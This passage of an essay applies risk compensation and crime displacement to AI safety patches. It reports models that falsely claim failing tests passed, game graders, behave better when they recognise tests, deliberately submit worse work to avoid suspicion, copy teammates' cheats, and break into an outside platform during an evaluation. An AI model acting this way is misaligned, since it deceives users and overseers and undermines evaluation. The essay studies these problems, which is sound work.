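At −0.25, the model still recognized that the tests were impossible but kept trying honest repairs for longer. At −0.5 it never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the failing test had passed. Someone who relied on those reports would be about as badly off as someone whose model had cheated. If false reports and cheating do equal harm, and the model made no such reports before, the offset is about two thirds (65/97).

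This side effect was easy to miss. On a solvable version of the task, the strongly steered model succeeded in all 20 runs, so any claim that it had passed was true. Its scores on standard ability tests fell by less than 6 points. The researchers found the fault only because they read what the model said after each failure. Their controls were good, since steering in a random direction did not change the cheating rate.

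The detailed results come from one model and mainly from one task. Steering cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 42% to 20% in Google's Gemma. On another task it made no difference to Gemma, perhaps because the instructions didn't make clear that the shortcut was forbidden.

He and colleagues saw a cruder version of the same problem with one of the patches they tried on Qwen3-4B, which trained the model directly away from its cheating answers. The exploit rate fell from 71.9% to 0.6%, but the model also answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, because it had stopped giving sensible answers. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing the visible signs of misbehavior can also leave the behavior itself in place.

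### Patched models that recognize tests

All of these results depend on the model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They compared it with the unpatched o3 on 26 evaluations that differed from the training, which gave them both a control and a wide catchment. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

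The patched model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the fall. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders.

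A patched model that can recognize tests could misbehave much more often in use than in evaluations. Suppose it never misbehaves when it takes a task for a test and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 90% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.5%. If it mistakes only 10% of ordinary tasks for tests, the rate in use will be 4.5%, nine times as high. A patch that raises test awareness also makes the unpatched model an unreliable control, because the patch changes how the model responds to being measured.

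Models can also adjust their behavior to avoid attention. Højmark and colleagues cite a case Anthropic documented, in which a Claude Mythos model obtained answers it was not authorized to see, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models in controlled experiments that learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests. Their ordinary performance scores sometimes stayed the same or improved as such shortcuts became more common.

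### Why closing loopholes can favor reward-seeking

A model that has stopped using one cheat may still look for others. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score highly and does it, whether or not the designers wanted that. Meinke gives the example of a model that notices it could rig the tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and solves the problem properly. The same model might rig the tests wherever it expected to get away with it.

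Suppose a developer trains a model on a hundred kinds of task, and twenty of them have scoring flaws, each exploitable by a different trick. A habit of using one trick earns extra reward on one kind of task, while reasoning about the grader earns it on all twenty. If the developer then fixes five of the flaws, the habits that exploited them become useless. Reasoning about the grader still earns extra reward on the other fifteen kinds of task, and on the five repaired ones it leads the model to do the work honestly, which scores as well as any other honest work. So the training removes five cheats without reducing the model's disposition to find them.

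Biologists describe how selection changes the average level of a trait with the Price equation. Its simplest form is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *z* is 1 if an attempt at a task involves reasoning about the grader and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is the reward the attempt earns, and a bar marks an average. If half of all attempts involve such reasoning and earn 0.8 on average, while the rest earn 0.6, the covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.7. The share of attempts with such reasoning then rises by about 7 percentage points, to 57%. If the developer repairs enough flaws to lower the 0.8 to 0.65, the share still rises by 2 points. Patching slows the growth of this reasoning but doesn't reverse it until attempts that involve it earn less on average than the rest.

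Real training is more complicated, but the same logic seems to apply. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training (2026)* uses the Price equation to track traits in training. In a small simulation, a trait that was not part of the reward became more common when it tended to occur with good results and rarer when it tended to occur with bad ones.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) develops a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, even reward-seeking that is very rare at the start can become dominant if the training is varied enough. This is awkward for developers, because varied training is also the usual remedy for patches that work in only one setting.

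The best evidence on real models comes from Højmark and colleagues, who tested whether a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Describing the grader in the model's instructions might make it suspect a test, so they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents instead. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy served as the other's control. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and then could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

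| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests about matters as trivial as quotation marks, later versions of o3 also sided more with the grader when its supposed preferences differed from those of users or developers. These versions came from a training run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI released. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised the average effect of beliefs about the grader from 33 to 86 points. Learning to cheat on particular tests apparently made the model more responsive to graders in general.

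The effect may not occur in all models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3's training may have differed from o3's in relevant ways.

Højmark and colleagues showed that reward-seeking grew as training went on. They didn't test directly for displacement, which would mean closing some loopholes, leaving others open and watching whether cheating moved to the open ones. The theory of displacement gives a reason to expect that shift, and it suggests that a developer would do better to repair many flawed scorers at once than to repair each one after a model has exploited it. For much the same reason, West Germany gained more from steering locks on every car than Britain did from locks on new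 cars only.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers increasingly run models as teams of agents that read and build on one another's work, so a model that rarely cheats alone can pick up cheating from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program and pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty and failed correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

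Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labeled as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models' parameters stayed the same throughout. Developers usually check a patch by testing a single agent, which would have missed most of this cheating.

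Part of the explanation is that acceptance works as permission. When lone agents were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had seen nobody cheat. Among agents in teams with an empty record who were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. But agents also learned how to cheat from the record. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats still cheated, so catching a cheat but leaving it visible gave only partial protection. When a later entry in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

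Vaid also checked whether the habit carried over to another task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over in a new conversation with only the first agent's notes, so the habit apparently depended on the earlier conversation.

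Cheating spread more slowly in larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in every network. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

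Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. It's therefore better to warn early, and best not to accept the cheat, which again means repairing the faulty test.

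Most of these figures come from one OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. Results also varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them, which suggests that training can make a model resistant. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

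## How developers, users and misusers respond to safer AI models

When an AI model becomes safer, its developer may release a more capable one, users may check its work less, and attackers may switch to a model with weaker safeguards. In economic models, developers' responses can cancel the whole safety gain or even raise overall risk, but only under demanding conditions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions in 2026 fit parts of this theory, but they don't show that safety work raised the total risk.

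### A developer that trades safety for capability

The economist Philip Trammell built a deliberately simple model of a developer with no rivals. Researchers outside the company first do some amount of safety work, *S*. The developer then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe, and the chance of survival is

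$$P = e^{-C/S}$$

The probability of survival is 1 when *C* is 0 and falls as *C* grows, but it falls more slowly when more safety work has been done. The developer's payoff is *C* + *k* if nothing goes wrong and 0 if there is a catastrophe, so *k* measures how much the developer prefers a world without the system to a catastrophe.

One more unit of capability raises the payoff by a proportion of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/*S*. The developer does best where the two are equal, which gives

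$$C = S - k$$

If *S* is smaller than *k*, deploying anything is too dangerous and the developer sets *C* to 0.

Suppose *k* is 1 and safety work doubles from 2 to 4. The developer raises capability from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%. Had it kept capability at 1, survival would have risen to 78%, so its response offset 178% of the expected gain. Survival falls because it depends on the ratio of capability to safety work, and capability triples while safety work only doubles. The developer's own expected payoff still rises from 1.21 to 1.89.

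The result depends on *k*. If the developer considers a world without AI as bad as a catastrophe, *k* is 0 and survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If it considers such a world worse than a catastrophe, safety work raises survival. Trammell thinks *k* is more typically positive, in which case safety work lowers survival.

But no real system offers unlimited benefits, so Trammell also considered a version in which *C* has a ceiling, set at the level a developer would choose if accidents were not a concern. The table compares the two versions for *k* = 1.

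| Safety work | Capability, no ceiling | Survival, no ceiling | Capability, ceiling of 1 | Survival, ceiling of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 72% | 0.5 | 72% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1 | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 1 | 90% |

With a ceiling, survival falls at first and then recovers. Trammell expects this U shape to be typical and gives aviation as an example. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because flying recklessly would save passengers only a little time and money. Stock-car drivers gain far more than commuters do from going slightly faster, which may be why they compensate more.

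The developer's best choice may also be bad for everyone else. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the dangerous valley problem, in which an improvement can make a system safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough for the deployment to benefit society. In the capped model, suppose other people get a tenth as much from each unit of capability as the developer does. The developer starts deploying once *S* passes 1, but other people are better off with the system only once *S* passes about 10.5.

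### Whether fear of accidents holds developers back

Safety work backfires in Trammell's model only when the developer would deploy much more capability if it weren't worried about safety. Where the ceiling already limits capability, as in the last two rows of the table, the developer can't respond by deploying more, so safety work reduces risk as people expect.

A critic of the model doubted that AI developers show this "meaningful restraint". If they are already going nearly as fast as they can, they can't speed up in response to better safety, and safety research is simply good. The critic thought a world with such restraint was possible but expected the main danger there to come from whichever developer underestimated the risk and pressed ahead. Much safety research helps developers form a shared picture of the risks, so it could make that world safer even if risk compensation was strong.

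Trammell largely agreed that there wasn't much restraint yet, but he saw a good chance of more in the future. If systems promised enormous benefits and carried large risks, he said, developers would gain much more from each safety improvement and have much more reason to hold back without it. He also said his model wasn't specific enough to settle whether the effect is large for AI.

Survival also depends on how safe the developer believes its system to be. Suppose the true value of *S* is 2 but the developer thinks it is 4. It chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1, and survival falls from 61% to 22%. A patch that only appears to work can therefore do harm by encouraging a release, even if it leaves the model unchanged. Testing that reveals a risk the developer had overlooked has the opposite effect. This is why Trammell treats evaluations differently from work that makes systems safer.

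In the model, the developer sees the safety work before it chooses. If it has already chosen, extra safety work can only help. In practice developers take time to respond, so a safety advance lowers the risk at least until the next, more capable release. The delay also makes compensation hard to measure, because it is difficult to link a release to a safety advance made months earlier. As a tentative example, Trammell suggests that training on human feedback made chatbots more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

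### Competition between developers

Competition gives a developer another reason to use a safety gain to increase capability. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by the research group Modeling Cooperation, presents a model based on work by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues. Companies in the model choose a point on a curve that trades safety against performance. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a company can have a safer system at the same performance or a better-performing one at the same level of safety. Competition pushes the company toward performance, which can eliminate the entire safety benefit.

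This model also has a limit, the "performance boundary", beyond which extra performance is too expensive. Companies that care little about safety already operate at this boundary, so a safety breakthrough makes their systems safer. Companies that hold back for safety reasons can respond to a breakthrough by raising performance, so only a large one is sure to make their systems safer. The model therefore implies that safety research helps most when developers are least careful.

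Modeling Cooperation thinks a complete reversal, with more total risk than before the breakthrough, is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". A reversal would require a particular formula for who wins the race and a safety improvement that works at every level of performance. Trammell's model similarly assumes that doubling *S* makes a very capable system safer in the same way as a weak one. Real patches are often narrower, like the safety training that worked in chat but not on agent tasks. A developer that understood those limits would have little reason to release a more capable agent because of such a patch, but one that tested only in chat might not understand them.

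Even a company that keeps spending the same share of its budget on safety can become less safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that divide their computing power between performance and safety, where better performance makes safety harder to achieve. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

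$$c^{\,\alpha - \theta\beta}$$

where *α* and *β* describe how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power, and *θ* how quickly safety gets harder as performance rises. With *α* and *β* at 0.5, doubling both budgets raises the odds by 19% if *θ* is 0.5 but lowers them by 29% if *θ* is 2. Jensen and colleagues also found that a subsidy for a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety, while one for a much more safety-conscious developer usually improves it.

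Other models support the concern about racing. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each firm devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms enter. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the outcome to be bad on balance, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. But if one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes another model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high. Safety work that lowered the risk could then turn a slow race into a fast one.

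In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, and not on the level of risk or their personal attitudes to risk. If real developers behaved that way, they would be just as careful with safer technology as with more dangerous technology. The experiment's race was much simpler than a company's decision about a product, so the result is mainly a reason to be cautious about models of behaviour that assume everyone responds precisely to the risk.

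Real companies face the pressure that the models describe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. It also finds little evidence on whether the voluntary safety measures adopted by several leading developers work in the long term.

### Safety rules that lower safety

Governments could limit these responses with rules, but a weak rule can make matters worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) considers two companies that work on the same product. The creator builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Each pays for the safety it adds, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

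A small example with their formulas shows how the rule can backfire. Each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the amount it adds.

| Rule | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
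| Creator must reach 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When only the specialist has to meet a safety minimum of 0.8, the creator knows that the product will reach 0.8 without its help. It stops paying for safety, which saves it 0.25 and loses it only 0.20 in revenue, and the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule. In this example, any minimum between 0.75 and 1 for the specialist alone has the same effect. A higher minimum raises safety, but the specialist bears nearly all the cost. If both companies face suitable minimums, neither can leave the safety work to the other, and both earn more.

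Here the creator responds to someone else's obligation, whereas a driver who compensates responds to his own protection. In both cases, a safety measure in one place leads to less care in another. Laufer and colleagues find the creator's response in a wide range of settings, as long as the creator would have invested in safety without the rule and the specialist makes a profit, but they haven't observed it in a real market.

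Companies that build on a general-purpose model can also give its developer a reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a market in which these companies bear some of the costs of an unsafe model, so the developer can charge more for a safer one. In this market, competition among the companies generally raises the developer's investment in safety. The paper assumes that the companies are all alike, but its result suggests that competition between a developer's customers can affect safety differently from competition between developers.

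### The climber who asks for chalk

Some philosophers have argued that safety work could be harmful even if no developer responds to it strategically. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a possible death. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

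1. A safety failure will occur at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the outcome worse.

If all four premises are true, we shouldn't provide safety measures for AI. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They present the argument as a puzzle in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise to give up. They don't extend it to things like sterilizing surgical instruments, because a sterile scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time.

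They consider three replies. The first, *optimism*, is that the first premise is false because safety can improve faster than danger grows. The second, *mitigation*, is that a failure will come but the second premise is false, because we can limit the damage, as a net would limit the climber's injuries. The third, *holism*, is that safety measures do make the first failure worse, but all their other consequences matter too, such as the benefits of AI in the meantime or what people learn from the failure.

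Cappelen and colleagues think this is too optimistic. Every safety mechanism depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. Preventing harm also requires precision that causing it doesn't, so each further step toward perfect safety is harder than the last. People might use AI to improve safety, but if its power to protect and to harm grew together, its power to harm would sometimes get ahead by chance, and a later lapse would do more damage.

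The disagreement is about how quickly the yearly risk falls. If the chance of a failure is 1% every year, the probability of a failure within a century is about 63%, and over a long enough time a failure is practically certain. If the chance starts at 1% and halves each year, the total probability never reaches 2%. Optimism therefore requires the risk to keep shrinking quickly while AI becomes more powerful, but it doesn't require perfect safety at any particular moment. Nobody has shown that the risk will shrink this way. But the argument's first premise is that it won't, and without that premise it follows only that safety work has a downside to weigh against its benefits. Safety work that made the first failure 50% more damaging would still be worth doing if it cut the chance of a failure from certain to anything below two thirds.

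Mitigation also seems more likely to work than the climbing story suggests. A developer can restrict an AI agent's access, which reduces the damage from a failure without making the agent more capable. Developers might still respond to the restrictions by giving agents more work, which would be risk compensation again.

### Releases and delays in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, was too dangerous for general release. It gave access only to a limited group of organizations that defend networks or maintain critical software, and said it hoped to release models of this class to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On June 9 it announced that the safeguards were ready and launched Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months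 had passed.

The safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests related to hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Testers in a public bounty program spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the classifiers, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic wrote that it had wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

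The case fits the main mechanism of Trammell's model. Anthropic held back a capable model because it worried about misuse, safety work reduced that worry, and a much wider release followed. So restraint isn't as rare as his critic suggested, at least for one kind of danger. But the release doesn't show a net increase in risk. The classifiers addressed the specific danger that had led to the restriction, and defenders had used the early months to fix software. Nobody knows when Anthropic would have released a similar model if the safeguards had taken longer, or what rivals would have released in the meantime.

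OpenAI's decisions were more cautious. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, and the company learned of it only a week later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused the training of new models for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test environments better. OpenAI learned from a failure far less serious than one causing 10,000 deaths, so the learning that holism depends on doesn't require a disaster.

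In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a further pause days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were good enough for it to keep going. Anthropic's position comes closest to risk compensation in a developer's own reasoning, because it cited confidence in its safeguards as a reason not to slow down. A company with better safeguards has less reason to slow down, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but it becomes one if the company is overconfident.

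OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and described it as significantly more resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Like Fable 5, it was a more capable model with stronger safeguards.

On September 28, OpenAI canceled the October release of an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. The model was better than earlier ones at completing hard tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to push ahead without asking for permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these two areas (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

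Trammell's formula predicts this too, since a developer that finds its system less safe than expected should deploy less of it. But a much simpler explanation also fits. A model that misreports its own work is a worse product, and a company could cancel it without thinking about catastrophe. OpenAI had also just been through an embarrassing security incident and, like Anthropic, was preparing for a stock market listing. Any of these could have influenced the decision, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

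The restraint may not have lasted long either. Zeff reported that OpenAI would focus on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer that cancels one model and soon ships a stronger one has delayed its progress by a few weeks. Whether total risk fell depends on how much safer the later model was.

The Chicago model's prediction that a firm's commitment to slow down will make its rivals slow down remains untested, because a two-week pause is too short to count as a lasting commitment. The heads of both companies joined other industry leaders in September in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The Chicago economists would expect such calls even from firms that mainly care about profit, because a common rule would protect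 each of them from being overtaken.

These cases also come from only two companies and from decisions that became public. Even a full record of release decisions would show only how developers responded. The change in risk would have to be estimated, because nobody can count catastrophes that didn't happen the way a study of displacement or road deaths can count crimes or crashes.

### Users who check less

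A user deciding whether to check an AI model's work faces the same kind of trade-off as a developer choosing the model's capability. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds any error, and a missed error loses the user two hours. Checking is worthwhile if more than about 4.2% of answers contain an error (5/120). If the model is wrong 10% of the time, a sensible user checks every answer and no errors get through. If the developer cuts the error rate to 4%, the same user stops checking, and 4 errors in every 100 answers get through.

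The user has behaved sensibly, since the average time lost per answer has fallen from 5 minutes to 4.8. But the number of uncaught errors has risen, which matters a great deal if they harm someone else, such as a patient or a customer. Peltzman had the same worry about pedestrians. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, the user would still not check, but only 1 answer in 200 would do harm. Reduced checking can therefore offset less of a large improvement than of a small one, which agrees with the U shape in Trammell's model.

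In practice people don't calculate like this, and they have to guess the error rate. Trust may grow with experience, as it seems to in partly automated cars, where drivers took their hands off the wheel sooner as the weeks went by. Hedlund's conditions also suggest that checking will decline, because someone who uses a chatbot every day notices how reliable it is, saves time by not checking and usually has nobody watching. But checking might fall by less than drivers' attention to the road does, because a person who asked for a report normally has to read it before using it, while a driver in a partly automated car has long stretches with nothing to do.

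False reports are especially harmful here. If a model sometimes makes mistakes but describes its work honestly, users can save time by reading its summary and checking only the doubtful parts. The dishonesty that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra would make this kind of checking fail. So would a patch that replaced visible cheating with false claims of success, as the strongest steering did in the experiment on impossible tests.

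Less checking would also distort the evidence about a patch. Complaints from users fall when a model makes fewer errors, and also when users stop looking for errors, so a developer that relied on complaints could mistake less checking for fewer errors. Police records have a similar problem, because recorded crime can fall when people report less of it. To measure the offset, a developer would have to plant known errors or check a random sample of accepted answers, and then compare users of the patched model with users of the old one.

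### Attackers who turn to other models

Unlike ordinary users, attackers want the harm that a safeguard prevents, so they have a reason to look for another way to cause it. Anthropic wrote that criminals who could make money from cyberattacks would be motivated to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It said its goal was to make this slow and costly enough that it could catch them before they did it on a large scale.

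A safeguard could move an attack instead of preventing it. A blocked attacker could switch to an open model, which runs without the developer's classifiers, or buy access to a commercial model from a reseller.

A rise in attacks that used open models would be consistent with displacement but wouldn't establish that safeguards had caused it. Attackers may choose open models because they are cheap or because they have improved, and might do so even if commercial models answered every request. A rise in resold access would be somewhat better evidence, because it would suggest that the buyers wanted a commercial model and couldn't safely get an account in their own name. The obstacle could still be the price or the risk of being identified, rather than the model's refusals.

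To measure displacement, an evaluator would need to know how many attackers tried a safeguarded model before switching, and whether attacks using open models grew faster after a developer tightened its safeguards than before. Comparing types of request would also help. If a developer blocked help with one kind of attack but not another, displacement should increase the use of open models mainly for the blocked kind.

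The safeguards could still have reduced harm even if some attackers switched models. Suppose half the attackers that a safeguard blocks turn to an open model, and their attacks do 40% as much damage as they would have done with the stronger model. Switching then offsets 20% of the safeguard's benefit (0.5 × 0.4). The best open models are some months behind the leading commercial ones, so attacks that need the strongest model should do less damage when attackers switch. Simple attacks that any recent model can help with could do almost as much damage as before. Some substitutes also have weak safeguards. Researchers who tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, in 2026 found its safeguards brittle.

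The offset could grow with time, as it did when heroin and fentanyl dealers expanded their business after OxyContin's reformulation. Open models can catch up through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Fable 5's classifiers screen for large-scale attempts to do this, partly because a copy could reach the public without safeguards. If the classifiers work, they slow the supply of substitutes, which nobody managed to do for heroin. They don't affect open models that improve in other ways.

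Better training against misbehavior doesn't necessarily help with attackers. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* calls this the bad principal problem. If the person an AI system obeys wants to do harm, a system that follows that person's wishes more faithfully does more harm. A patch that stops an agent from cheating, deceiving its user or giving up on hard tasks also makes it more useful to a criminal. The classifiers address this danger because they judge the request, whereas a patch for honesty or obedience changes how the model treats its user.

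## How a patched AI model compares with an offender and a driver

The table lists the cases described so far. For offenders, the second column gives the close substitute they could turn to. For people protected by a safety measure, it gives what they could gain by taking more risk. For an AI model, it gives another way to earn the same reward or do similar harm.

| Who adapted, and to what | Substitute, or gain from risk | Could see the measure's limits | Net result |
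|---|---|---|---|
| Dealers and prostitutes, policing in Jersey City | Poor | No | Less street crime, nearby too |
| Thieves, extra patrols in Bogotá | The next street | Probably | Total crime fell by 2% at most |
| Car thieves, hidden trackers in US cities | Cars without trackers | No | Sharp fall in theft |
| Car thieves, trackers on known models in Mexico | Same models in nearby states | Mostly | 48% fall, 18% of it offset |
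| Car thieves, steering locks on all German cars | No unprotected cars | Yes | 20% fewer vehicle thefts |
| Car thieves, steering locks on new British cars | Older cars | Yes | Risk moved to older cars, no early fall in total |
| Car thieves, Dutch immobilizers | Older cars, fewer each year | Mostly | Net fall of about 40% |
| Motorcycle thieves, German helmet fines | Poor for most | Yes | Fall of almost two thirds |
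| People misusing OxyContin, harder pill | Heroin | Yes | No fall in overdose deaths, later a rise |
| People in crisis, non-toxic gas in Britain | None close enough | Yes | Lasting fall in suicides |
| Drivers, seat belts | Quicker trips | Hardly | Fewer deaths, little offset |
| Drivers, antilock brakes | Quicker trips | Yes | Little or no gain in early studies |
| Drivers, stability control | Quicker trips | Rarely | Far fewer fatal crashes |
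| Drivers, partial automation | Free time at the wheel | Yes, with practice | No convincing gain |
| Stock-car drivers, safer cars | Places in the race | Yes | More crashes, no more injuries |
| Cyclists, helmets | Quicker trips | Partly | Little sign of riskier riding |
| Boxers, loss of headguards | Freer punching before the ban | Yes | More cuts, concussions uncertain |
| Rugby tacklers, lower tackles in England | None sought | Does not apply | No fall in concussions |
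| Pedestrians, face masks in Paris | Slight | Partly | Slightly closer, still better protected in a model |
| AI model, about 120 good examples | None on offer | No sign of it | Malicious answers almost vanished, other faults rarer |
| AI model, safety training in chat | Agent tasks, left out of the training | Possibly | Good in chat, still bad on agent tasks |
| AI model, steering against cheating | False reports | Not tested | No cheating, false reports in 13 of 20 runs |
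| OpenAI's o3, training against covert actions | Unknown | Sometimes recognized tests | Fall from 13% to 0.4% in tests |
| AI developers, better safeguards | Stronger or wider releases | Partly | Wider release, total risk unknown |
| AI users, fewer errors | Time saved on checking | Partly | Unknown |
| Attackers, safeguards on commercial models | Open models | Yes | Unknown |

Harm was displaced on a large scale where people had a close substitute and could tell what the measure didn't cover. British car thieves could see which cars were old. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* lists this as one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gains, at least in the short run. People who misused OxyContin could also see what had changed, and in much of the country they could buy heroin, which was more dangerous.

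The results were much better where one of these conditions was missing. American thieves had plenty of cars without trackers to steal but couldn't tell which ones they were. German motorcycle thieves knew what the police were checking, but most had nothing as good to steal instead.

The second column hardly separates the driving cases, where Hedlund's condition about noticing a device explains more.

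Several cases don't fit the rule. Dutch thieves could guess which cars had immobilizers and could steal older cars instead, but theft still fell because there were fewer older cars each year. Stock-car drivers had a strong reason to take more risks once they were better protected, but they kept most of the safety gain, probably because a wreck still loses the race. Airbags are the opposite kind of exception, because drivers may have compensated for them even though they couldn't feel them working. Bogotá may not be a bad outcome, because the estimates there are compatible with a small fall in crime.

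A table like this is weaker evidence than comparisons within a single case, such as those between states with more and less heroin, or between Canadian drivers who had and hadn't seen what their antilock brakes could do.

### Motive

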